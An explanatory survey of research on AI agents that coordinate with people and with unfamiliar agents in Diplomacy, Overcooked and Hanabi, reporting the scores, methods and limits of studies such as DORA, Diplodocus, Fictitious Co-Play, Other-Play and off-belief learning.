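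If a Diplomacy game ends in a draw, each player's score is their squared number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squared numbers. The scores add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3%. Subtracting that average from every score makes the game zero-sum.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) warned that methods for Diplomacy could not rely on the convenient properties of two-player contests. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested this in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) by training an agent called DORA purely by self-play, once for a two-player variant and once for the full game.

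The two-player variant, France against Austria, keeps the map and the rules but leaves no one to ally with. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, and averaged 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for chance. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of games against it, much like the adversaries that beat KataGo. Self-play was still enough to beat people who had not used a computer to search for DORA's weaknesses.

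In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on records of human play. DORA scored 11.0%, less than an equal share. One SearchBot among six DORAs did even worse, scoring 1.1%. When each played alone among six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates human moves, DORA scored 22.8% and SearchBot scored 49.4%.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to incompatible equilibria. Two players may both benefit from attacking a third, but they have to agree on where to attack, whose unit attacks and whose supports it. Each arrangement can be stable among players who expect it, but an agent that expects a different one ends up supporting attacks that never come. DORA also had trouble without human players. When the researchers trained it again from a different random seed, one version scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and 3.2%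 with the roles reversed.

### Staying close to human play

One remedy is to start with a model of human play and improve it by self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent this way that scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, but only after they froze the network that suggested moves during training and stopped the training early. Without these restrictions, such agents match human moves less and less often as training continues.

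The 2022 paper by Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept up the pull towards human play throughout training. Their method replaces a player's payoff u with

u − λ D(π, τ),

where π is the player's policy and τ is a model that imitates people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, which grows when π often picks moves that τ rates as unlikely. The number λ sets how heavily the difference counts.

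If we ignore a smoothing term that shrinks during the calculation, the probability of choosing a move a is then proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the move's expected score. Suppose people give order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, and B would raise the expected score by 0.02. With λ at 0.1, the player chooses B about 12% of the time. With λ at 0.01 this rises to 45%, and at 0.001 the player chooses B almost always. Lowering λ therefore moves the player from playing much like a person toward playing to win.

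The agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as having a range of λ values, while it usually plays with a very low one itself. In effect, it predicts human-like moves from the others and looks for a good reply. It can still make a move that few people would make, if that move works well against players who behave like people.

To test this, the researchers ran 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one AI agent, and the people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The organisers paid participants by the hour so that nobody would profit from secret deals. The four agents were DORA, two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, an approximate best response to a model that simply imitates people. Each agent played 50 games. The researchers had also tested all four in a pool of AI agents.

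| Agent | How it learned | Average score among AI agents | Average score with six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Best response to a model of people | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 13% |

The scores with people have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are too uncertain to rank Diplodocus above the best human players, or clearly above BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. Among the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first and DORA 32nd. The four agents had finished in nearly the same order against the pool of AI agents, possibly because several programs in that pool had learned from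 human games.

However, these scores do not show whether Diplodocus was good for its allies. When Diplodocus-High averages 27%, the six people share the remaining 73%, or about 12% each, which is less than the 14% they would each get from an equal split among all seven players. An agent could earn the same 27% by helping its allies against the others or by betraying them at the right moment. One piece of evidence comes from three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

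### Cicero and the full game

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate between moves. Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, played this version with people and wrote its own messages to them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games, but concludes that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. Mastery would require, among other abilities, keeping messages consistent with moves and discussing plans at every level, from single attacks to whole alliances.

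Diplomacy has the same problem as Capture the Flag, except that the advantage comes from planning instead of quick reactions. A player who predicts everyone's moves well can win many games without being an ally whom others understand or trust. The 2024 assessment listed negotiation among the things people still did better than AI. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so that comparison may be out of date, but we would still need to check whether other players understood and trusted a newer model that won.

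Dizdarević and colleagues later applied a technique similar to the one behind Diplodocus to Hanabi, a game where all players share one score. They trained agents to stay close to human play, so that the agents could stand in for human partners in tests of Hanabi programs.

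## Overcooked: pairing agents with people in a shared kitchen

Team contests make it hard to tell whether an agent wins through its own skill or through teamwork. Carroll and colleagues removed the opponents and built a game in which two players cook together and share one score. The game became one of the most popular tests of cooperation between people and AI.

### The game and its five kitchens

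The game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and a test game lasts 400 steps. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. A cook can carry only one item at a time.

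There are five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is a single small room where the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate room. One room is better placed for filling the pots and the other for serving.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. The cooks block each other unless they go round it in the same direction.
- Forced Coordination puts the onions and dishes on one side of a counter and the pots and serving counter on the other, so neither cook can make a soup alone.
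- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter. A cook can carry onions all the way round, but it is quicker to pass them across the counter.

A good cook can therefore score without any help in four of the five kitchens, which makes the shared score harder to interpret.

### One model for training and another for testing

Carroll and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They discarded incomplete games and pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They split the games randomly in half and used behaviour cloning to train a model of human play on each half. They used one model as a practice partner for an agent and kept the other, the human proxy, only for tests.

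The models were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. In the first three kitchens, most of the models, paired with copies of themselves, scored about as well as an average person, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The researchers then trained three main kinds of agent. The self-play agent practised with itself. The population-trained agent practised in a group of three, in which an altered copy of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. The human-aware agent practised with the first model of human play. In most kitchens it started with self-play and gradually switched to practising with the model, because agents that started with a competent model tended to leave the cooking to it.

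The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with agents of their own kind but far lower with the human proxy. They struggled even to match the score the cloned model got with the proxy in their place. The human-aware agent did better. Some of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy was a weaker cook than a trained agent. To see how much, the researchers trained another agent with the proxy, and this agent scored far higher with the proxy than the self-play agent did.

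They also tested a planning program in two of the kitchens. It worked out a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, took one step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. It outscored the agents trained by self-play when paired with a copy of itself, but its score fell sharply with the proxy, apparently because it expected its partner to move as efficiently as possible. Giving the planner an accurate model of the proxy improved the score. Giving it the other cloned model left the pair stuck in loops, so an inaccurate model of the partner could be worse than none.

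### Sixty people and three agents

Sixty people then played online, each cooking with only one of the three agents in all five kitchens. Teams with the human-aware agent scored highest in three kitchens. In the remaining two, they scored about the same as the better of the other agents' teams.

The statistical test gave F(2,224) = 6.49. F compares the differences between the three groups of teams with the variation within each group, after allowing for the kitchen and which cook the person controlled. If the choice of agent made no difference, F would usually be around 1 and would reach 6.49 less than 1% of the time. In follow-up comparisons, teams with the human-aware agent did better than teams with the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and teams with the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

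These figures exclude 41 games in which people did not seem to be trying to cook. Many of these players watched the agent or got in its way. They knew it was an AI, and the researchers suspected they wanted to see what would make it fail. When Carroll and colleagues put these games back in, the lead over the population-trained agent held, but the lead over the self-play agent fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). They had removed similar numbers of games for each agent before calculating the results, so there is no sign that they favoured one. But the case against self-play rests on a fairly small difference between groups that averaged 20 people each.

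### How the agents failed and how people made up for it

Carroll and colleagues also reported some observations from the games, which they call speculative. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, but people used both. The agent would wait idly for the person to serve a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually expected traffic to flow one way for each part of the job. People had no such preference, so the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. The human-aware agent could lead or follow. When carrying a dish to a finished soup, it took the shortest path even if the person was in the way, but when carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

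In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always delivered soup by going right and then down, even when the person was blocking the corner and another route was free. People noticed and learned to keep the corner clear.

People's ability to learn probably explains why the gap between agents was smaller with people than with the proxy. The proxy could not change its behaviour during a game, but people could learn an agent's habits and work around them. This helped the self-play agent most, because it had the most habits to work around. The human-aware agent gained less, partly because it had trained with a model that never adapted.

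The proxy therefore exaggerated the harm done by self-play training. A score with real people understates that harm, because it includes gains from the person's adjustments. If a team does badly at first and improves while the agent's policy stays fixed, the improvement comes from the person.

### Practice partners at every level of skill

Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents need to learn about people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argued that a wide range of artificial partners would do instead. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

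1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed. Because they never meet, they can settle on different habits, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise round a loop.
2. Save each agent at three points: before training, when it behaves randomly; when it earns about half its final score; and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from hopeless to expert.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, picking one at random for each game. Only the new agent learns, so it has to adapt to its partners and cannot wait for them to adapt to it.

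To test the method, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents, in random order, and earned 10 cents for every soup. Besides agents trained with the method, the mixture included agents from self-play, from a population of 32 agents that had trained together, and from Carroll and colleagues' human-aware method. After every two games, the players said which of the two partners they preferred.

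Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup overall (p < 0.001 against each alternative) and did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. People also preferred it to each of the other agents, although its lead over the human-aware agent was narrow (p = 0.047). Preferences did not always match scores. People clearly preferred the human-aware agent to the population agent, even though teams with either one delivered similar amounts of soup.

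The new agent also avoided some of the failures seen in 2019. In kitchens with two pots, it used one pot about 55% of the time, close to how people behaved, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. It also moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests it got stuck behind its partner less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

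When Strouse and colleagues left out the saved beginners and trained an agent with only the 32 finished partners, its deliveries with a human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and it did much worse with people too. Keeping the beginners but cutting the number of training runs from 32 to 4 lowered deliveries only to 8.4. Practice with partners who made mistakes seems to have mattered more than practice with partners who had many different habits.

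The claim that human data is unnecessary needs two qualifications. Strouse and colleagues trained the rival human-aware agent on only half of the five games recorded per kitchen, so a better model of people might have narrowed the gap. And although they trained their own agent without human data, they used recordings of people to build the human proxy, one of the partners they used to choose agents for the human trial.

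### Can self-play be rescued by variety?

Carroll and colleagues had raised another explanation for their results. A cloned model behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so an agent that practises with it meets a wider range of situations. The agent may have benefited from this variety rather than from the model's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, because the population-trained agent should also have met more variety, and the planner could handle any situation, yet both did badly with the proxy. But they accepted that self-play over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost points, and suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens.

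In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered bulb lights up, and whichever button she pressed, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The players don't need to agree on anything beforehand, but agents trained by self-play failed with strangers because Bob had seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used. An agent that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone. Training with more varied partners would not have helped in the lamp game described earlier, where red could equally well mean left or right.

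Gessler and colleagues trained two groups of ten agents by self-play to find out which kind of problem the kitchens pose. For the second group, they repeatedly paired the agents with one another, saved every tenth position, and started later self-play games from the saved positions. These agents still trained only with themselves. The table gives the agents' average scores with copies of themselves and with the other nine in their group.

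| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with copies | Ordinary self-play: with strangers | Varied starts: with copies | Varied starts: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting positions nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than doubled the scores with strangers in the two loop-shaped kitchens. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar positions, and that the game is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. The results only partly support the first claim, since gaps of 71 and 44 points remain in the two loops. The saved positions also came from games among the same ten agents that later served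 as the strangers, so each agent had practised in positions that those partners tend to create.

People create other positions, such as kitchens with plates left on several counters. Gessler and colleagues tried this with the agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration and found that it could stop them making progress, even in Cramped Room. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down. In the table, self-play agents lose only 2 points in Cramped Room when they meet AI strangers. The demonstration used different agents, but its failures suggest that agents that do well with AI strangers may still do badly with people.

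Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran an experiment much like the one Carroll and colleagues had suggested, training an agent by self-play in an environment that changed from game to game. Their first example is a grid on which two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. If the squares and starting points never move, agents learn fixed habits, such as "red goes up and blue goes down", and fail with partners that learned the reverse. A Fictitious Co-Play agent handled both kinds of partner but failed when the squares moved slightly. Fixed habits don't work when the squares move every game, so an agent has to take account of where its partner is going. The agent with varied training scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid it had never seen, where a perfect partner would have scored 0.955.

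Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens for Overcooked. It takes the walls from one of the five original layouts and places the pots, onions, dishes and serving counters at random. In their trial with people, the agent trained on these kitchens scored higher than population-trained agents, and participants rated it above every other agent for cooperation.

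Self-play training can therefore produce a useful partner, at least in kitchens built on these five plans. A self-play score still does not measure cooperation, because an agent and its copy could share a private convention that happens to work in every kitchen. Jha and colleagues had to pair their agent with other agents and with people to tell that it had learned something more general.

### Counting what the cooks do for each other

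The main result in all these studies is the number of soups. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, objected that a team can still score well when the person compensates for an agent that does nothing useful. They proposed counting how often one partner's actions make the other's possible.

Their measure describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, the facts it makes true. Two actions are interdependent if different players take them and the effect of the earlier one supplies a precondition of the later one:

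add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ),

where add(aⱼ) is the set of facts that player j's action makes true and pre(aᵢ) is the set of facts that player i's later action needs. For example, if Ann puts an onion on the counter, the fact "onion on counter" becomes true, and the agent needs that fact to be true before it can pick the onion up.

An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. First, the object must end up in the finished product, here a soup that the team serves. Second, the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. For example, the hand-over counts if the agent puts Ann's onion in a pot and the team serves the soup, but not if the agent puts the onion back on the counter and Ann picks it up again.

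Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study, and paired them with four agents in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. One agent came from Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), and the other three came from later methods (MEP, HSP and COLE) that build the pool of practice partners differently. The table shows each agent's average team score and average number of constructive interdependencies.

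| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Counter Circuit: interdependencies | Forced Coordination: score | Forced Coordination: interdependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 56.9 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 44.1 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 60.6 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 35.3 | 7.06 |

The correlation between the score and the count was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues concluded that the score is a reasonable guide to cooperation when the task requires it, but not when cooperation is optional.

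The strong correlation is less informative than it looks, because the number of hand-overs in Forced Coordination is roughly the score divided by five. Each soup earns 20 points and needs four hand-overs, since three onions and a dish must come from the other side of the counter. COLE's 56.9 points therefore correspond to 2.84 soups and 11.4 hand-overs, almost exactly the number in the table. The same calculation comes within 0.2 of the count for the other three agents.

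It adds more in Counter Circuit. COLE's teams made nearly four soups there, which takes more than 11 onions, but averaged fewer than two useful hand-overs. The agents did not take up 70% to 98% of the openings people gave them. Some of these may not have been invitations, since the measure counts any onion left on a counter as an opening, even if the person only wanted free hands. In Forced Coordination, where players can only cook by passing items across the counter, the agents still did not take up 37% to 41% of openings.

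A test with a scripted partner gives clearer evidence. The partner only placed onions on the central counter of the Counter Circuit layout, for the agent to pick up and cook. HSP and FCP never used these onions and scored zero. COLE scored 36 but ignored 89% of the chances to cooperate. It averaged 0.60 constructive interdependencies, compared with 4.43 if both partners had followed the passing strategy.

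### When is it a fault to work alone?

A pair can work well together and still have a low count. Suppose two cooks each run their own pot, stay out of each other's way and serve eight soups, while another pair passes onions back and forth and serves six. The second pair would have the higher count despite serving fewer soups. The measure follows objects from one player to another, so it does not capture stepping aside in a corridor or leaving the nearer pot to a partner. Carroll and colleagues and Strouse and colleagues had treated such behaviour as evidence of good coordination.

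This may help explain a puzzling result from the study's questionnaire. In an extended version of the paper, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) reported that participants in Counter Circuit agreed slightly, on average, that the agent had responded to their attempts to work together (3.33 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral). The researchers took this as a reason to distrust people's impressions, but participants may have noticed forms of cooperation that the measure leaves out.

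Agents paired with their own copies can earn the same score with very different numbers of constructive interdependencies. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's pairs averaged 10.2 interdependencies and HSP's only 1.8. Biswas and colleagues also trained three of the methods with a bonus for constructive interdependencies. The agents produced more of them, but their task scores stayed about the same.

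The agent's response to a partner who wants to work together matters more. Passing onions is the faster method in Counter Circuit, but it is risky because onions pile up on the counter if the other cook ignores them. Working alone is sensible with a partner who also works alone, but it is a fault when the partner keeps offering onions and the team serves nothing, as happened to HSP and FCP with the scripted partner. An average count over many games can't distinguish these cases. An evaluator would need to record what each partner was trying to do and compare the team's score with what it could have scored if the agent had cooperated.

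### Kitchens where the cooks cannot see everything

In the classic kitchen, both cooks can see every onion, every pot and each other, so only the partner's intentions are hidden. Some researchers limited what their agents saw for practical reasons. Strouse and colleagues, for example, gave their agents a 7-by-7-cell view because the agents learned better that way, while people saw the entire kitchen. But neither cook knew anything important that the other could not find out by looking.

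Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2, a new version of the game, to make hidden information matter. It limits each cook's view and can show the current recipe to only one of them, so the other has to infer it from signals or from the partner's actions. In some kitchens, agents have to settle on a signal during the game, because no fixed habit will work with every stranger. In others, one cook has to demonstrate the recipe. Practice in varied positions was not enough to solve these kitchens. Other-Play, which avoids arbitrary conventions, helped in some of them, but every method performed poorly in many, especially those that required agents to adapt during play. All the partners in these tests were AI agents.

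Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, ran a trial with people using Burrito-PO, their version of a related game about making burritos. Each cook sees only a 7-by-7 window centred on themselves, and the rest of the kitchen is black. They chose the window size by measuring how often agents could see their partners. With a 3-by-3 window, the cooks in one kitchen never saw each other, so each was in effect working alone. With a window of 9 by 9 or more, the cooks saw each other most of the time, so the game hardly differed from the fully visible one.

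Their agent, PIP, continually estimates where its partner is and what the partner will do next. It learns to make these estimates in training from the partner's true positions and actions, but in play it uses only its own observations. To test whether the estimates were useful, Yang and colleagues switched them off in a trained agent. Its scores dropped, especially with partners who spent the most time out of sight.

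In the trial, 66 people each played a two-minute game with PIP and with two earlier agents, GAMMA and GOAT, without knowing which was which. All the players, human and AI, had the restricted view. Teams with PIP averaged 476 points, compared with 356 for GAMMA and 370 for GOAT. Forty-eight of the 66 people chose PIP as the easiest partner to cooperate with. People also rated PIP highest for predictability and for adapting to them. GOAT's teams scored slightly more than GAMMA's, but people rated GAMMA higher in every category of the survey.

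This is good evidence that PIP is the best partner of the three. It's harder to say how good a partner it is, because the study did not include pairs of people for comparison. It's also unclear how much difficulty the restricted view added. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested PIP with a full view of the most open kitchen, it scored 256 with a set of AI partners, compared with 249 with the restricted view. The restricted view hides the least in that kitchen, so it may lower scores more in the other three.

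The windows in Burrito-PO also hide things only temporarily, because a cook can walk over to a pot and see what is in it. In OvercookedV2 a cook may have no way to learn the recipe except by interpreting what the partner does, so the team depends on both players interpreting actions the same way. Yang and colleagues considered OvercookedV2 but decided against it because it would have changed the coordination problem and the testing method as well as what players can see.

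## Hanabi with AI partners: near-perfect with itself, lost with strangers

Hanabi players can never look at their own cards, whereas the cooks in Burrito-PO can go and see what is hidden from them. Hanabi players have to infer their cards from hints, the cards they can see, and guesses about what their partner meant. Some agents play almost perfectly with copies of themselves but score close to zero with strangers.

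### The rules and one hint

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing the partner. The team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives, and a player has three options each turn:

- Give a hint, which costs a token. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand.
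- Discard a card, which earns a token back.
- Play a card. If its colour needs that card next, it joins the stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and a life.

After playing or discarding a card, the player draws a new one. The game ends when the team completes all the stacks, when it loses its third life, or when each player has taken one last turn after the deck runs out. Every card in the stacks earns a point, so a perfect score is 25. Under the published rules, which Bard and colleagues follow, a team that loses its third life scores zero. Some other researchers let it keep its points.

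Suppose Ann opens the game by telling Ben that his newest card is red. The literal content of the hint is that this card is red and his other four are not. If Ann holds no red cards, Ben's card could be any of the ten red cards in the deck, and only the three 1s are playable. Going by that alone, he would lose a life 70% of the time by playing it.

But Ben can also ask why Ann used a token on that card. A red 4 could not be played for a long time, while a red 1 would score at once. If Ann gives such hints only for playable cards, Ben's card must be a red 1 and he can play it safely.

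Another partner might mean something else. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to save a card. If Ann had that habit, she might be protecting the only red 5. Ben would then lose a life by playing it, and the team could never complete the red stack.

The finesse, in which Ann's hint about Carl's red 2 was meant to make Ben play a red 1, depends even more on shared understanding. If Ben doesn't know the move, Carl plays the red 2 too early and the team loses a life. With such a partner, Ann would do better to give a plain hint.

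### Scores with copies, strangers and people

Siu and colleagues collected published scores for two-player Hanabi. The table shows five of the agents.

| Agent | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Human-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

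ACHA and SAD learned by self-play. An auxiliary task also trained SAD to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard, or not known to be either. Hu and colleagues think this encouraged agents to rely on facts. Their Other-Play agent combined the task with their own training method.

The four trained agents score within 1.4 points of each other in self-play, but from 1.0 to 22.5 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues found one reason for SAD's low cross-play score when they compared two separately trained copies. One copy named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the other interpreted that hint as telling it to play the second card.

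Cross-play scores predict play with people better than self-play scores do, but still only weakly. SAD with the auxiliary task came within 1.4 points of Other-Play in cross-play but fell 6.6 points short of it with people. Intentional AI had by far the lowest self-play score of the five, yet did almost as well with people as Other-Play.

Siu and colleagues warn against exact comparisons because the studies used different numbers of games and different partners. The cross-play scores for SAD and Other-Play also leave out the worst agent in each group of 12. With every agent included, SAD with the auxiliary task averaged 17.7 and Other-Play 22.1, so the table overstates how well these agents play with unfamiliar partners.

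The bottom two rows can be compared more safely, because both human-play scores come from Hu and colleagues' trial with 20 members of a board game club. Each person played one game with each agent. To even out the luck of the deal, two people played each deck, one with each agent. The Other-Play agent's team scored higher on 15 decks, lower on three and the same on two. The self-play agent in this trial had averaged 21.0 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, which gave little sign that it would do poorly with people.

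The teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% with the self-play agent, but they kept their points. Under the published rules, those games would have scored zero. The self-play agent's average could then not have exceeded 3.75 points, even if its three surviving teams had all scored 25, and Other-Play's could not have exceeded 13.75.

### Other-Play: shuffling the colours

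Swapping the names of two colours in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged. Mathematicians call such a relabelling a symmetry, and five colours allow 120 of them, counting the one that changes nothing. Self-play training looks for the pair of policies with the highest value J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

the average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a relabelling picked at random and φ(π²) is the partner's policy with its colours renamed. In practice, the training program shuffles the colour names separately for each player before every game. One player's red may be the other's green.

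This makes private colour codes useless. In the lamp game, for example, if the training program swapped the partner's colours in half the games, the pair's average would fall from 20 to 10, the same as guessing. Swapping colours would not affect a habit that treats all colours alike, such as hinting 1s at the start of a Hanabi game.

Hu and colleagues prove that a policy's Other-Play score equals the score of two players who each pick one of its relabelled versions at random. Two designers who can't agree on labels are in the same position. If one uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that both designers know the game's symmetries and have no shared associations with the labels. People do have such associations, and they are not trained by Other-Play.

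Other-Play also allows arbitrary conventions that don't depend on which colour is which. One agent learned to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". That rule stays the same when the colours are renamed, but a stranger couldn't guess it. Without the auxiliary task, Other-Play agents averaged only 15.3 in cross-play.

### Off-belief learning: taking hints literally

In self-play, a hint's meaning depends on when players give it, and the best time to give it depends on its meaning. Many different codes are consistent in this way, and each training run may settle on a different one. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removed this circularity by treating the past and the future differently.

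Their agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, but expects everyone to follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. At level 1, π₀ picks moves at random. A random player doesn't choose hints to suit the partner's hand, so a hint that a card is green means only that it is green. The value of a situation to player i is then

V(τⁱ) = E[ V^π₁(τ) ], with τ drawn from B_π₀(τ | τⁱ).

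Here τⁱ is what the player has seen and done, τ is a possible full history of the game, and B_π₀ gives the probability of each history if π₀ had made all the moves. V^π₁(τ) is the expected score from τ onward if everyone follows π₁.

The researchers can, in principle, solve this from the last turn backwards. The beliefs on that turn depend only on π₀, which is fixed, so they determine how good each move is. Those values then determine the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues prove that the result is unique if players take turns and choose among moves with a fixed, small amount of randomness. Two designers who start from the same π₀ should therefore arrive at the same policy without discussing conventions.

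One illustration is a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob, who has to name it. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without affecting the score, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and earn half a point.

Self-play agents learned to signal the animal with the light. When the researchers paired separately trained agents, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10, because some agents used "on" to mean cat and others used it to mean dog. An off-belief agent doesn't treat the light as a signal, so guessing from it is worth 0 points on average. Removing the wall takes 5 points from the team's score but lets Bob guess correctly and earn 10, so the team finishes with 5 whichever agents play.

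It matters that the agent assumes randomness only about the past. The researchers also trained an agent to do its best with a partner who always acts randomly, and it ended the game for 1 point because it expected Bob to waste the information even with the wall gone.

At level 2, the agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 player had made them. It can infer, for example, that its partner probably had a reason for passing over a promising move. Each further level uses the one below in the same way. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that signals playable cards by naming ranks, and Colour Bot is a similar agent that the researchers rewarded early in training for giving colour hints.

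| Agent | With itself | With separately trained agents of its kind | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 |

Level 1 shows that a team can earn almost 21 points without conventions. Conventions add about three points when both players share them, but a team can lose far more when they don't. Other-Play's score falls from about 22 to 4 when it is paired with Colour Bot, which prefers colours to ranks.

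The off-belief agents still make some assumptions about their partners, though fewer. Level 1 agents assume that the partner will act sensibly on facts. Higher-level agents also assume that the partner will choose hints roughly as an agent one level below would. From level 2 to level 4, scores rise with Colour Bot and fall slightly with Rank Bot, which suggests that the agents were learning a colour convention of their own.

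*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) gives direct evidence of this. At level 5, 40% of the cards the agent played were ones its partner had just pointed out by colour. Based on the hints' literal content, 41% of these plays should have failed, but fewer than 1% did. The agents had come to treat a colour hint as a signal to play.

Hu and colleagues concluded that better cross-play had led directly to better cooperation with people, but no people played in their experiments. Their evidence came from pairing agents with a model cloned from human games. Level 4 scored 16.8 with that model, and Other-Play scored 8.6.

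Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, paired off-belief agents with partners trained by other methods. The off-belief agents did poorly with several self-play agents. They could improve with further training, but they needed millions of samples of play with the new partner, far more than a person would have the patience to provide. Agents trained by ordinary self-play adapted just as fast in most cases.

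### Finding the finesse in human games

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much people read into hints. It calculates the exact probability that each card played would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then subtracts the actual failure rate. If a partner's choice of moves conveys nothing beyond its literal content, the difference should average zero over many games. In 425 games from the website hanab.live, the difference was 26 percentage points. For off-belief agents, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

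Fukushima and Puphal looked for the situations that made people's gap larger. They found 193 cases in which a player received a colour hint about one card and immediately played a different card that had never been hinted. This is what a finesse looks like in the game records. Going by the hints' literal content, about 70% of these plays should have failed, but only 6% did. People played a card straight after a colour hint about a different one in 2.6% of their plays, compared with 0.3% for the level-5 agent, whose gap in such plays was much smaller.

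The researchers suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce a finesse. The agent interprets each hint as if the policy one level below had given it, and a chain of policies that starts with literal hints may never reach a hint that points to a different card.

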